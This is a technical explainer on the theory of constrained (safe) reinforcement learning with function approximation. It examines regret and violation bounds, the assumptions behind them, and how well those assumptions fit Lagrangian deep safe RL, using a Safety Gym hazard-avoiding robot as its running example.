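# Assumptions behind constrained reinforcement learning theory with function approximation, and whether they hold for deep safe RL

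## Constrained reinforcement learning and the five assumptions

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to collect more reward over time. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a cost, and aims to maximise reward while keeping the cost within a budget. Its main use is safety. A designer who wants a robot to work fast and rarely hit things can put speed into the reward and collisions into the cost, without having to guess in advance how much speed one collision is worth.

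Theorists have proved bounds on how much reward a constrained reinforcement learning agent loses, and how far it exceeds its cost budget, while it is learning. When the problem is too large for a table and the algorithm must estimate values from features of the situation, the proofs rely on some or all of five assumptions: realizability, Bellman completeness, known cost features, a known Slater margin and a tractable planning oracle. Deep safe reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks under a cost constraint, mostly uses the same kind of algorithm without checking any of these assumptions.

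### A robot with a budget

A standard test problem comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks released with *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019). In the Goal task, a robot drives to a target, and a new target appears elsewhere when it arrives. The floor has circular hazards that do not physically block the robot. Each step the robot spends in a hazard has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost budget is 25, so the robot may spend at most 25 steps per episode in hazards on average. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the suite, and the experiments in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still use the same episode length and budget.

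The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At step $h$ of an episode of $H$ steps the agent sees a state $s_h$ and takes an action $a_h$. It then receives a reward $r_h(s_h,a_h)$ and a cost $c_h(s_h,a_h)$, both between 0 and 1, and the environment moves at random to a next state. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its reward value and cost value are the totals it can expect from the starting state:

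$$V_r^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big], \qquad V_c^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

The agent must maximize $V_r^\pi$ subject to $V_c^\pi \le b$. The functions $Q_r^\pi(s,a)$ and $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ give the same expectations for the rest of an episode, starting from state $s$ and action $a$. Their learned estimates are called the reward critic and the cost critic, respectively. Many theory papers instead require a utility to reach at least some threshold. Setting the cost to one minus the utility turns that constraint into a budget, and the theorems carry over.

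Because the budget applies to an expectation, a policy that spends 100 steps in hazards in one episode out of four, and none in the others, meets a budget of 25 exactly.

### Putting a price on cost

Most algorithms work with the Lagrangian, which charges the agent a price $\lambda \ge 0$ for each unit of cost over the budget:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^{\pi} - \lambda\,\big(V_c^{\pi} - b\big).$$

The policy is chosen to maximize $L$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ to minimize it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot has only two routes. The short one earns a reward of 20 and has a cost of 50 hazard steps, and the long one earns 10 and has no cost. With a budget of 25, the best policy takes each route half the time, for an average reward of 15 and an average cost of exactly 25. If $\lambda$ is fixed below 0.2, the short route gives the larger $L$. Above 0.2 the long route does, and at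 0.2 the two are equal. No fixed $\lambda$ makes the even mixture better than both routes, which is why *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) warns against confusing a CMDP with the ordinary problem that results from fixing $\lambda$.

A primal-dual method therefore keeps moving the price. In each episode the algorithm of Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation*, published in 2022, fits a reward critic and a cost critic to all the data so far, leaning towards optimism where data are scarce. It then favours actions with a high $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$. Finally it compares the estimated cost value $\hat V_c$ with the budget and updates

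$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\{\max\{\lambda + \eta\,(\hat V_c - b),\,0\},\ \xi\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\xi$ a cap. The price rises when the policy overspends and falls when there is slack.

### Regret and two kinds of violation

Let $\pi_k$ be the policy in episode $k$ and $\pi^*$ the best policy that meets the budget. Regret is the reward lost over $K$ episodes:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\pi_k}\big).$$

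For the constraint there are two measures in use. Writing $[x]_+$ for $\max\{x,0\}$,

$$\text{net violation} = \Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c^{\pi_k}-b\big)\Big]_+, \qquad \text{positive-part violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_c^{\pi_k}-b\big]_+.$$

The two measures differ only in whether violations are clipped at zero after they are summed over episodes or before, but the difference is large. Suppose the toy robot takes the short route in every odd episode and the long route in every even one. After any even number of episodes, its net violation and its regret are both zero. Its positive-part violation, however, grows by 25 every two episodes without bound, because half of its episodes cost twice the budget.

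Primal-dual methods are prone to this kind of swing. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) bounded the positive-part violation of algorithms that plan by linear programming. For their algorithms that use Lagrange multipliers, they could bound only the net violation, which allows "error cancellations", where safe episodes offset unsafe ones. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) gave the first primal-dual algorithm with a sublinear bound that does not allow cancellations. The bound of Ghosh and colleagues, which covers large state spaces, is on net violation. This is a weak kind of safety for a robot among people, because later safe behavior does not undo an earlier injury.

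### Why tables fail, and what √K promises

The algorithms of Efroni and colleagues keep a table entry for every state and action. Their bounds on regret and violation are of order $\sqrt{S N H^4 K}$, where $S$ is the number of states and $N$ grows with the number of transitions that can occur. The robot senses its surroundings through lidar, a set of continuous distance readings. Rounding just ten of these readings to ten levels each gives $10^{10}$ states. No policy can exceed its budget by more than $H$ per episode, so the violation bound is informative only when it is below $HK$. This requires more than $S N H^2$ episodes, here at least $10^{16}$. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for $10^4$ episodes.

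With linear function approximation, the designer describes each state-action pair by a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ features, and the algorithm estimates values as weighted sums of those features, so what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gave the first such algorithm that provably needs only polynomial time and data and no simulator, for problems without a constraint. Ghosh and colleagues added the constraint and proved that regret and net violation are both of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, up to logarithmic factors. This bound has $d^3$ in place of $SN$, so it doesn't depend on the number of states.

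A bound of order $\sqrt K$ on a total gives a bound of order $1/\sqrt K$ on the average per episode, so running four times as many episodes halves the bounds on average regret and average overrun. These bounds hold with high probability for the run as a whole, but not for any particular episode, including the last. They are also more informative about how fast the averages shrink than about how large they are. With 64 features and episodes of 1,000 steps, the bound falls below the trivial one only after about $d^3H^2 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{11}$ episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

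### The five assumptions

*Realizability* means that the function class, the set of functions the critics can represent, contains the value functions that the algorithm has to estimate. If the robot's future cost depends on a hazard behind it, but its features describe only what lies ahead, no choice of weights will predict that cost correctly, however much data it collects. The designer therefore has to choose a class wide enough to contain the true value functions before training starts. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) requires the true features to be among the candidates, and its guarantee does not cover classes that lack them.

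The Bellman backup of an estimate of future cost is the cost of the present step plus the expected value of the estimate at the next step. *Bellman completeness* means that the backup of any function in the class is also in the class. A class that contains only the robot's true cost function and the zero function is realizable, but the backup of the zero function is the cost of the present step alone, which is not in the class. The algorithm fits its critic at each step to the backup of its critic at the next step, so the class must contain the backups of inaccurate estimates as well as the true cost function.

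With *known cost features*, the algorithm receives in advance a feature map in which the cost is a weighted sum, $c_h(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \theta_h\rangle$. For the robot, one coordinate of $\phi$ could be 1 inside a hazard and 0 outside. A robot with lidar isn't given this coordinate and has to infer it from the readings. Some papers also assume the weights are known, as *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) does for simplicity. Liu, Xiong and colleagues call the need for known features a central limitation of earlier work and remove it, though the cost must still be linear in the same unknown features that govern the transitions. Their violation bound grows like $K^{3/4}$ over $K$ episodes, so halving the bound on average violation takes sixteen times as many episodes.

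The *Slater margin* $\zeta$ is the budget minus the lowest cost any policy can achieve. The theory assumes that this margin is positive and that the algorithm knows it, or at least a positive lower bound on it. If the budget is 25 hazard steps and the most careful driving possible still incurs 5, $\zeta$ is 20. Ghosh and colleagues use $\zeta$ to cap the Lagrange multiplier at $\xi = 2H/\zeta$, here 100, because the optimal multiplier cannot exceed $H/\zeta$. This is awkward because the algorithm needs to know how safe the safest policy is before it has found a safe policy. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* makes the same assumption, with a known margin and an unknown policy that attains it.

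A *planning oracle* is a subroutine that, by assumption, exactly solves an optimization problem over policies or models, such as "find the best policy for this robot when each hazard step carries a penalty of $\lambda$". Dynamic programming can do this when the states and actions fit in a small table, but with continuous observations it becomes a full reinforcement learning problem. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, objected to earlier primal-dual methods on this ground and replaced the oracle with a policy update that is easy to compute. Liu, Xiong and colleagues need an oracle again, to search for features. With a finite set of candidates, they can do this search exactly. They have no polynomial-time guarantee for neural networks, and their experiments used a substitute that their theorem does not cover.

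Few theorems need all five assumptions separately. Ghosh and colleagues assume a linear CMDP, in which transitions, rewards and costs are all linear in a known $\phi$. The backup of any function is then also linear in $\phi$, so this one assumption covers realizability, completeness and the cost features. Their algorithm also needs the Slater margin, but it needs no oracle because it uses least-squares regression and an explicit formula for the policy.

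### The same loop with neural networks

Deep safe reinforcement learning methods usually run a primal-dual loop with neural networks and check none of the five assumptions. In the common recipe, which *SGPC* (2026) describes, one network is the reward critic and another is the cost critic, and the algorithm alternates between updating the policy and $\lambda$. Applying this recipe to the standard algorithms PPO, SAC and TD3 gives PPO-Lag, SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag.

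In SafePO, the algorithm library that Ji and colleagues released with their benchmark, the documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* gives the multiplier a cost limit of 25, a starting value of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. It has no setting for the Slater margin. Ray and colleagues used networks with two layers of 256 units, and nobody has shown that such networks can represent the robot's true cost function, let alone that they are closed under Bellman backups. The networks learn their own features from the lidar readings. The policy is updated with a limited number of gradient steps instead of an exact planner.

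The multiplier update is the part of the loop that deep safe RL shares most closely with the theory, but even this update has had little testing. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) describes automatic updates as standard practice with limited empirical evidence behind them.

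## Where each assumption enters a regret and violation proof

Formally, a *linear CMDP* has, at each step $h$, unknown vectors $\theta_{r,h}$ and $\theta_{c,h}$, and an unknown list $\mu_h$ of $d$ measures over states, such that

$$\mathbb{P}_h(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\mu_h(s')\rangle,\quad r_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_{r,h}\rangle,\quad c_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_{c,h}\rangle.$$

The algorithm receives $\phi$ and has to learn everything else. Any problem with finitely many states and actions fits this form with one feature per state-action pair, but then $d$ is the number of pairs and the features give no advantage over a table. A small $d$ strongly restricts the transitions. If the features are nonnegative and sum to one, every next-state distribution is a mixture of the same $d$ distributions, with weights $\phi(s,a)$. A robot with deterministic transitions would need at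 least as many features as there are distinct next states, because mixtures of $d$ distributions include at most $d$ deterministic ones.

### One episode of the algorithm

In episode $k$ the algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues works backwards from the last step to the first. At each step it fits the cost critic by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The target for each earlier episode $\tau$ is the cost observed at that step plus the current estimate of future cost from the state that followed:

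$$w_{c,h}=\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{\tau<k}\phi_\tau\big[c_\tau+\hat V_{c,h+1}(s'_\tau)\big],\qquad \Lambda_h=I+\sum_{\tau<k}\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^{\top}.$$

The same regression with rewards in place of costs gives $w_{r,h}$. The algorithm then shifts both fits in the favourable direction, and shifts them further where it has less data:

$$\hat Q_r=\min\{\langle w_r,\phi\rangle+\beta u,\,H\},\qquad \hat Q_c=\max\{\langle w_c,\phi\rangle-\beta u,\,0\},\qquad u=\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}.$$

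The shift $\beta u$ is the optimism bonus. With one feature per state-action pair, $u$ equals $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ visits to the pair. Since $\beta$ is of order $dH$, the bonus stays above $H$, the largest possible value, until a pair has had about $d^2$ visits, or some 4,000 with 64 features, ignoring constants and logarithms. Until then the cost critic returns zero for that pair, even if the driving is hazardous. The theorem can therefore bound the violation during learning but cannot rule it out.

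From the two critics the algorithm forms a softmax policy,

$$\pi_k(a\mid s)\propto\exp\!\big(\alpha\,[\hat Q_r(s,a)-\lambda_k\hat Q_c(s,a)]\big),$$

which favours actions with a high combined score and becomes greedy as $\alpha$ grows. The value estimates $\hat V_r$ and $\hat V_c$ are the averages of the critics under this policy. After running the episode, the algorithm updates $\lambda$ by the rule given earlier, with step size $\eta$ and cap $\xi=2H/\zeta$. Ghosh and colleagues set $\alpha=K\log|\mathcal A|/(2(1+\xi+H))$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, and $\eta=\xi/(H\sqrt K)$. Both settings use the length of the run, $K$. When $K$ is unknown, restarting with a doubled guess costs only a constant factor.

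### The inequality behind both bounds

The proof adapts a decomposition by Efroni and colleagues. For every number $y$ between 0 and $\xi$,

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Regret}(K)+y\sum_k\big(V_c^{\pi_k}-b\big)\;\le\;&\underbrace{\tfrac{y^2}{2\eta}+\tfrac{\eta H^2K}{2}}_{\text{dual drift}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\Big[\big(V_r^{\pi^*}-\lambda_kV_c^{\pi^*}\big)-\big(\hat V_r^k-\lambda_k\hat V_c^k\big)\Big]}_{\text{policy gap}}\\&+\underbrace{\sum_k\big(\hat V_r^k-V_r^{\pi_k}\big)+y\sum_k\big(V_c^{\pi_k}-\hat V_c^k\big)}_{\text{prediction error}}.\end{aligned}$$

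Setting $y=0$ bounds the regret, and setting $y=\xi$ bounds the regret plus $\xi$ times the net violation. A duality argument then bounds the violation alone. The rest of the proof shows that the three terms on the right grow no faster than $\sqrt K$.

### Regression error

Take any estimate $\hat V$ of future cost, right or wrong. In a linear CMDP its Bellman backup is

$$c_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(s')\big]=\Big\langle\phi(s,a),\;\theta_{c,h}+\int\hat V\,d\mu_h\Big\rangle,$$

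which is exactly linear in the known features. Realizability, Bellman completeness and known cost features all enter the proof in this one line. The regression is aiming at a function it can represent, so only the ridge penalty and random noise separate the fitted weights from the right ones. Ghosh and colleagues show that together they cause an error of at most $\beta u$, the size of the bonus.

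The three assumptions cause different errors when they fail. If the transitions were linear in $\phi$ but the cost were not, the reward critic would still be sound, but the cost critic would settle on a best linear fit with a bias. That bias would remain as the bonus shrank with more data, so $\lambda$ would respond to a wrong cost. If the class held the true cost function but lacked Bellman completeness, the backup of $\hat V_{c,h+1}$, which is a shifted and clipped estimate, could lie outside the class. The error at step $h+1$ would then pass into the target at step $h$, and so on back to the start of the episode. Without a known $\phi$, the algorithm can't compute $\Lambda_h$, so it can't measure where its data are thin. A slightly wrong feature map also leaves a bias that more data does not remove, though a smaller one.

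### Why the proof counts functions

The noise is harder to bound. The regression averages $\hat V_{c,h+1}(s'_\tau)$ over the next states in past episodes, and the proof has to show that these averages are close to the expectations. For a function chosen before the data was collected, a standard concentration inequality gives an error of order $H\sqrt d$ in the relevant norm. But $\hat V_{c,h+1}$ is fit to the same episodes, so it may be large on the sampled next states because they were sampled.

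The remedy is to prove the inequality for every value function that the algorithm could produce. There are infinitely many, so the proof uses a finite set such that every possible value function lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of some function in the set. The smallest size of such a set is the *covering number* $N_\varepsilon$. The inequality then holds for all functions in the set at once, with an error of order $H\sqrt{d+\log N_\varepsilon}$.

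The logarithm of the covering number is roughly the number of free parameters times a logarithmic factor. A critic with $d=64$ features has 64 weights, but its bonus also depends on a $64\times64$ matrix, so the number of parameters is of order $d^2$. Jin and colleagues had already counted the critics this way for problems without a constraint. The resulting error is of order $dH$, which sets the size of $\beta$.

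The bonuses along the agent's path sum to at most order $\beta H\sqrt{dK}$ over the run, since each visit to a direction in feature space reduces later bonuses there. Substituting for $\beta$ gives $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, the leading term of the final bound. The covering number contributes two of the three factors of $d$ under the root.

### Why a greedy policy breaks the count, and softmax repairs it

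Value functions depend on the policy as well as the critic. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, a 2026 paper on problems without a constraint, uses a lemma that bounds the covering number of the value class by the product of the covering numbers of the critic and policy classes. A class of policies that change abruptly can therefore make the bound too large to be useful, even when the critics are simple.

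Without a constraint, the usual policy is greedy and its value is $\max_a\hat Q_r(s,a)$. If two critics differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, so do their maxima. With a constraint, the algorithm maximizes $\hat Q_r-\lambda\hat Q_c$ but has to estimate reward and cost separately. A small change in the critics still changes the maximum of the combination only slightly, but it can switch the maximizing action and make the separate reward and cost estimates jump.

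In the example of the robot with two routes, the routes tie at $\lambda=0.2$. At $\lambda=0.199$ a greedy policy takes the short route, and the cost value is 50. At $\lambda=0.201$ it takes the long route, and the cost value is 0. The best combined score changes by only 0.05 between these multipliers, while the cost value changes by 50. However finely a finite set of multipliers is spaced, it leaves gaps around 0.2 where a nearby member gives a cost value that is wrong by 50. The algorithm can't be expected to avoid such ties, because its updates steer $\lambda$ towards 0.2.

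Softmax makes the switch gradual. With $\alpha=1$, the cost value in the same example moves from about 25.6 to about 24.4. In general, if two combined critics differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the probabilities of their softmax policies differ by at most $2\alpha\varepsilon$ in total, so an ordinary grid over critics and multipliers also covers the value functions. The algorithm sets $\alpha$ proportional to $K$, which makes the policy nearly greedy when $K$ is large and requires a much finer grid. The finer grid loosens the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the grid spacing only logarithmically.

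A separate reason to avoid a greedy policy is that the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to randomize, as Efroni and colleagues stress and as happens for this robot. The later paper *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) also uses a softmax over a combined critic, with a log covering number of order $d^2$, and gets zero violation in every episode by assuming a known safe policy. The counting step is easy to get wrong. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025), which treats constraints that apply at every step, corrects an error in an earlier paper on constrained RL.

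### Optimism

The policy gap is the difference between the best safe policy's true combined value and the algorithm's estimate of its current policy's combined value. Because the bonus is at least as large as the regression error, the reward critic is never too low and the cost critic is never too high. By induction from the last step to the first, the estimated combined value at the start is at least the true combined value of every policy, including $\pi^*$, up to a small loss from softmax.

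Optimism needs the same three assumptions as the regression, because a bias that the bonus does not cover would stop the estimates from being optimistic. If the cost critic overestimates the cost of the best safe policy's first action, for example, the algorithm may never take that action and so never collect the data that would correct the estimate. It would then lose a fixed amount of reward in every episode, and regret would grow in proportion to $K$.

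*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* reduces what a primal-dual proof needs from its critic to three conditions. The critic must be at least as large as its own Bellman backup, its estimates must be close to the true values, and they must stay bounded. The proof applies to any estimator that meets these conditions, so it could in principle cover a neural critic. But the cost critics in standard Lagrangian deep RL are trained by plain regression without an optimism bonus, and nothing in that training enforces the first condition.

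### Policy suboptimality

A softmax policy sometimes picks a suboptimal action, which loses at most $\log|\mathcal A|/\alpha$ per step. Over $H$ steps and $K$ episodes, with the chosen $\alpha$, the total loss is at most $2H(1+\xi+H)$, which does not depend on $K$. For the robot with $H=1000$ and $\xi=100$, this bound is about 2.2 million units of reward, as much as 2,200 perfect episodes could earn, and the leading term is far larger.

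The explicit softmax formula replaces the planning oracle that would otherwise enter the proof here. At each visited state, the algorithm scores every action and normalizes the scores. This requires a finite set of actions, so a robot with continuous steering has to round its controls to such a set. With a policy network, gradient steps only approximate the softmax target. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* includes this gap in its analysis as an explicit error term. The error enters at every update, and more data on rewards and costs would not reduce it.

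### Dual drift

The remaining term comes from the multiplier. Each update moves $\lambda$ by at most $\eta H$, and expanding the square $(\lambda_{k+1}-y)^2$ and summing over episodes gives

$$\sum_k(y-\lambda_k)\big(\hat V_c^k-b\big)\le\frac{y^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta H^2K}{2}.$$

For $y\le\xi$ and the chosen $\eta$, the right side is at most $\xi H\sqrt K$. This bound depends on Slater's condition, which makes $\xi=2H/\zeta$ finite. The counting step also depends on it, because the grid has to cover all possible multipliers. Without a margin, $\xi$ is not finite and this argument fails in both places.

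The formula for the cap may be looser than necessary. Ghosh and colleagues test their algorithm on a simulated machine with up to nine waiting jobs and ten steps per episode. The problem is small enough to use one feature per state-action pair, so the linear CMDP assumption holds exactly. The constraint counts each job left at the end as half a unit and sets a budget of half a unit, so the true margin cannot exceed 0.5. They set it to 1, which makes the cap at most half of what the theorem prescribes. Over 200,000 episodes the regret still grew like $\sqrt K$, and the net violation oscillated and approached zero. The overestimated margin did no visible harm, but a ten-state problem is weak evidence about larger ones.

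### The bounds, and the earlier result of Ding and colleagues

Adding up the terms gives the bounds on regret and net violation stated earlier. Ghosh and colleagues write them in terms of the total number of steps, $T=KH$:

$$\text{Regret}=\tilde O\big(\sqrt{d^3H^3T}\big),\qquad\text{net violation}=\tilde O\big(\sqrt{d^3H^3T}\big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides logarithms and the dependence on $\zeta$. Regret is in units of reward and violation in units of cost, both summed over the whole run, so for the robot the second bound counts hazard steps beyond the budget. Running the algorithm with a slightly smaller budget brings the net violation to zero once $T$ is large enough, at the price of an extra factor $H$ in the regret bound. Some episodes may still exceed the budget.

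Ding and colleagues had earlier proved bounds of order $dH^{2.5}\sqrt T$ on both regret and constraint violation for an algorithm called OPDOP (Optimistic Primal-Dual Proximal Policy Optimization). Their model is the linear kernel CMDP, in which $\mathbb{P}_h(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\psi(s,a,s'),\theta_h\rangle$ for a known $\psi$. The unknown vector $\theta_h$ is the same whatever value function the algorithm is estimating. OPDOP can therefore pair each past transition with the value estimate it had at the time, which was computed before the next state was observed, so the proof needs no covering number.

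In return for this saving, OPDOP has to integrate $\psi$ against the value estimate over all next states. A designer can compute this integral exactly only for convenient models and otherwise has to approximate it by sampling. Ding and colleagues say that OPDOP need not store its policies, because it can compute them recursively, but Ghosh and colleagues say it has to keep past policies and value estimates. The second account seems right when there are too many states to tabulate, since the policy at a state the agent has never visited depends on every earlier critic's estimates at that state.

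For equal $d$, Ghosh and colleagues' bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$ and smaller by a factor of $H$, which makes it 125 times smaller with 64 features and 1,000 steps. But $d$ counts different things in the two models, and neither model contains the other. For a problem with $S$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions, one feature per state-action pair gives $d=S|\mathcal A|$ in the linear CMDP, while the corresponding kernel features give $d=S^2|\mathcal A|$.

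### When the reward changes between episodes

*Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) treats reward as a loss to minimize. The loss function can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, and the algorithm sees the whole function after each episode. The cost still comes from a fixed distribution. The bounds on regret and net violation are of order $K^{3/4}$, the first sublinear bounds for this setting. The worse rate comes from the covering number.

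When the reward changes between episodes, the critic for the latest episode is a poor guide to the next one, so the policy has to build on all past critics. The proof then bounds $\lambda$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between a strictly safe policy and the current one. This divergence grows without bound as the current policy's probability of an action that the safe policy uses approaches zero. OPDOP uses a common fix, which is to mix a little of the uniform policy into the current one before each update.

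In a linear CMDP, each mixing step adds another weighted exponential to the formula for the policy. This makes the policy class richer, and after $n$ mixing steps its log covering number is of order $n^2d^2$. Mixing in every episode would make the bonus grow in proportion to $K$, and the bound would be vacuous. Yu, Bae and Lee therefore mix only once every $K^{3/4}$ episodes and add a term to the dual update that pulls $\lambda$ towards zero between mixing steps. This leaves at most about $K^{1/4}$ mixing steps, so the bonus is larger by a factor of $K^{1/4}$ and the bound grows from order $\sqrt K$ to order $K^{3/4}$. In a run of 10,000 episodes, they would mix every 1,000 episodes and the bonus would be ten times as large.

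Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, removed the mixing and recovered $\sqrt K$ for both regret and violation, even when the cost function also changes between episodes. They compare the agent with the best policy that meets the budget in every episode. Their dual update uses a regularizer that adapts during the run, and their proof tracks an exponential function of $\lambda$, so the divergence no longer appears in the bound on the multiplier. That argument alone would allow $\lambda$ to grow exponentially in $K$, which would raise the log covering number from order $d^2\log K$ to order $d^2K$. They therefore clip $\lambda$ at a polynomial in $K$ and prove that the clipping does not disturb the dynamics.

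Their algorithm does not take $\zeta$ as an input, and the bounds hold even when no policy is strictly safe. A second version also achieves $\sqrt K$ for positive-part violation. So the Slater margin that earlier proofs required is not necessary for linear CMDPs. The proof still assumes a linear model with a known feature map, and the regression step depends on that assumption as much as it did in 2022.

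## Realizability: can the function class represent the values?

In a linear CMDP, every policy's values are linear in the known features. The algorithms estimate values, not transitions, so a natural alternative is to assume linear values and nothing about transitions. How well this works depends on which policies' values are assumed to be linear. The table summarizes what is known for problems with a reward and no constraint, where most of the results are. Each row assumes more than the row above it.

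| Linear in the known features | Episodes needed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| The optimal policy's action values | Exponential in the worst case | Exponential in the worst case |
| Every policy's action values | Polynomial | Polynomial algorithm known for deterministic transitions only |
| Transitions and rewards (a linear MDP) | Polynomial | Polynomial |

### Only the optimal values

If the optimal action values $Q^*$ are linear in $d$ features, an agent that knew the $d$ weights could act optimally by taking the highest-valued action in each state. But Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that some of these problems with horizon $H$ need at least $\min(e^{\Omega(d)},\Omega(2^H))$ samples, even with a simulator that returns a sample from any state and action on request.

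The construction relies on the fact that a $d$-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly orthogonal vectors, though at most $d$ can be exactly orthogonal. Every state has one action for each of these nearly orthogonal vectors, and the weight vector of $Q^*$ equals the feature vector of one secret action. The secret action is better than the others in every state, and the others look almost alike. Only the last step has random rewards, and there the secret action's advantage is exponentially small. The advantage grows by a constant factor with each step back towards the start. The planner therefore learns almost nothing from any of the exponentially many wrong guesses it could make.

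When $H$ is large, the theorem's explicit bound is about $e^{(d-1)/128}$, which grows exponentially with the number of features $d$. It is less than 2 for 64 features and about $10^{34}$ for 10,000, so the theorem does not rule out learning with a small, well-chosen feature set.

It also needs exponentially many actions. *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (Weisz, Amortila and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that the optimal state values are linear and that the number of actions $A$ is a small constant. Its planner, TensorPlan, comes within $\delta$ of the optimal reward using a number of simulator calls polynomial in $(dH/\delta)^A$. For a robot with $d=64$ features, $H=1{,}000$ steps and $A=5$ actions, that quantity is about $10^{24}$ at $\delta=1$. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (2021)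 assumes that the best action beats all others by a fixed margin and lets the learner return to states it has already visited. Without such returns, the learner can still need exponentially many samples, even with the margin. A robot in a warehouse can't go back to an earlier state the way a simulated robot can.

### Every policy's values

The stronger assumption is that for every policy $\pi$ and step $h$ there are weights $\theta_h^\pi$ with $Q_h^\pi(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h^\pi\rangle$. This is still weaker than assuming a linear MDP. Suppose a robot starts at a junction. Going left earns a reward of 1 immediately, going right earns the same reward one step later whatever the robot does next, and neither earns anything else. Both actions have value 1 under every policy, so they can share the same features. But they lead to different states, and in a linear MDP two actions with the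 same features must lead to the same distribution over next states.

Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023), in *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs*, showed that the two assumptions differ only because of states like this junction. They define the range of a state as the most that the choice of action there can change the value of any policy. If every state has a range of at least some $\alpha>0$, the problem is a linear MDP, with weights that may grow as $\alpha$ shrinks. Where the range is close to zero, the agent can take a fixed action and skip ahead until it reaches a state where its choice matters. Their algorithm learns which states to skip while it learns a policy for the linear MDP that remains. It was the first to need only polynomially many episodes under $q^\pi$-realizability without the ability to reset to earlier states, but it has to solve optimization problems for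 which they give no efficient method.

*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm, with regret of order $\sqrt{d^2H^6K}$, for problems with random starting states and rewards but deterministic transitions. After each episode, the algorithm finds the last step at which earlier data covered the robot's state and action poorly, and stores only the total reward from that step on. All later states are well covered, and the algorithm never changes its policy in well-covered states, so the stored total remains a fair sample of the current policy's value. With random transitions, the same action could lead to a poorly covered state next time, where the policy still changes. Physics simulators often have deterministic dynamics, but the Goal task does not qualify, because each new target appears at a random place.

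*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) shows that learning can be computationally hard when values are linear only for a restricted set of policies, even with a full simulator. The results cover two such sets, both defined by a known feature map. For greedy policies, it is NP-hard to come within 0.05 of the best policy in the set. For softmax policies, the time needed is exponential in roughly $d^{1/3}$, under a standard conjecture that randomized algorithms cannot solve 3-SAT in subexponential time. Primal-dual methods play softmax policies, so their designers can't in general assume linear values only for the policies their methods can play and keep the computation efficient.

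### What a budget adds

A primal-dual method needs a function class that contains both $Q_r^\pi$ and $Q_c^\pi$ for every policy $\pi$ it might play. With a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, it could choose actions from the optimal values for the reward $r-\lambda c$ alone, but $\lambda$ changes during learning, and each $\lambda$ has its own optimal policy. The dual update also needs $Q_c^{\pi_k}$ separately, for a policy $\pi_k$ that may be neither optimal nor safe.

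A function class can represent the reward values exactly but fail to represent the cost values. This happens in a variant of the two-route robot example where both routes earn a reward of 10, one has 80 hazard steps and the other has none, and the budget is still 25. A designer who chose features to predict reward might describe both routes by the same single feature, $\phi=1$. With $w=10$, the function $w\phi$ then gives the exact reward values of every policy, but no $w$ gives a cost of 80 on one route and 0 on the other.

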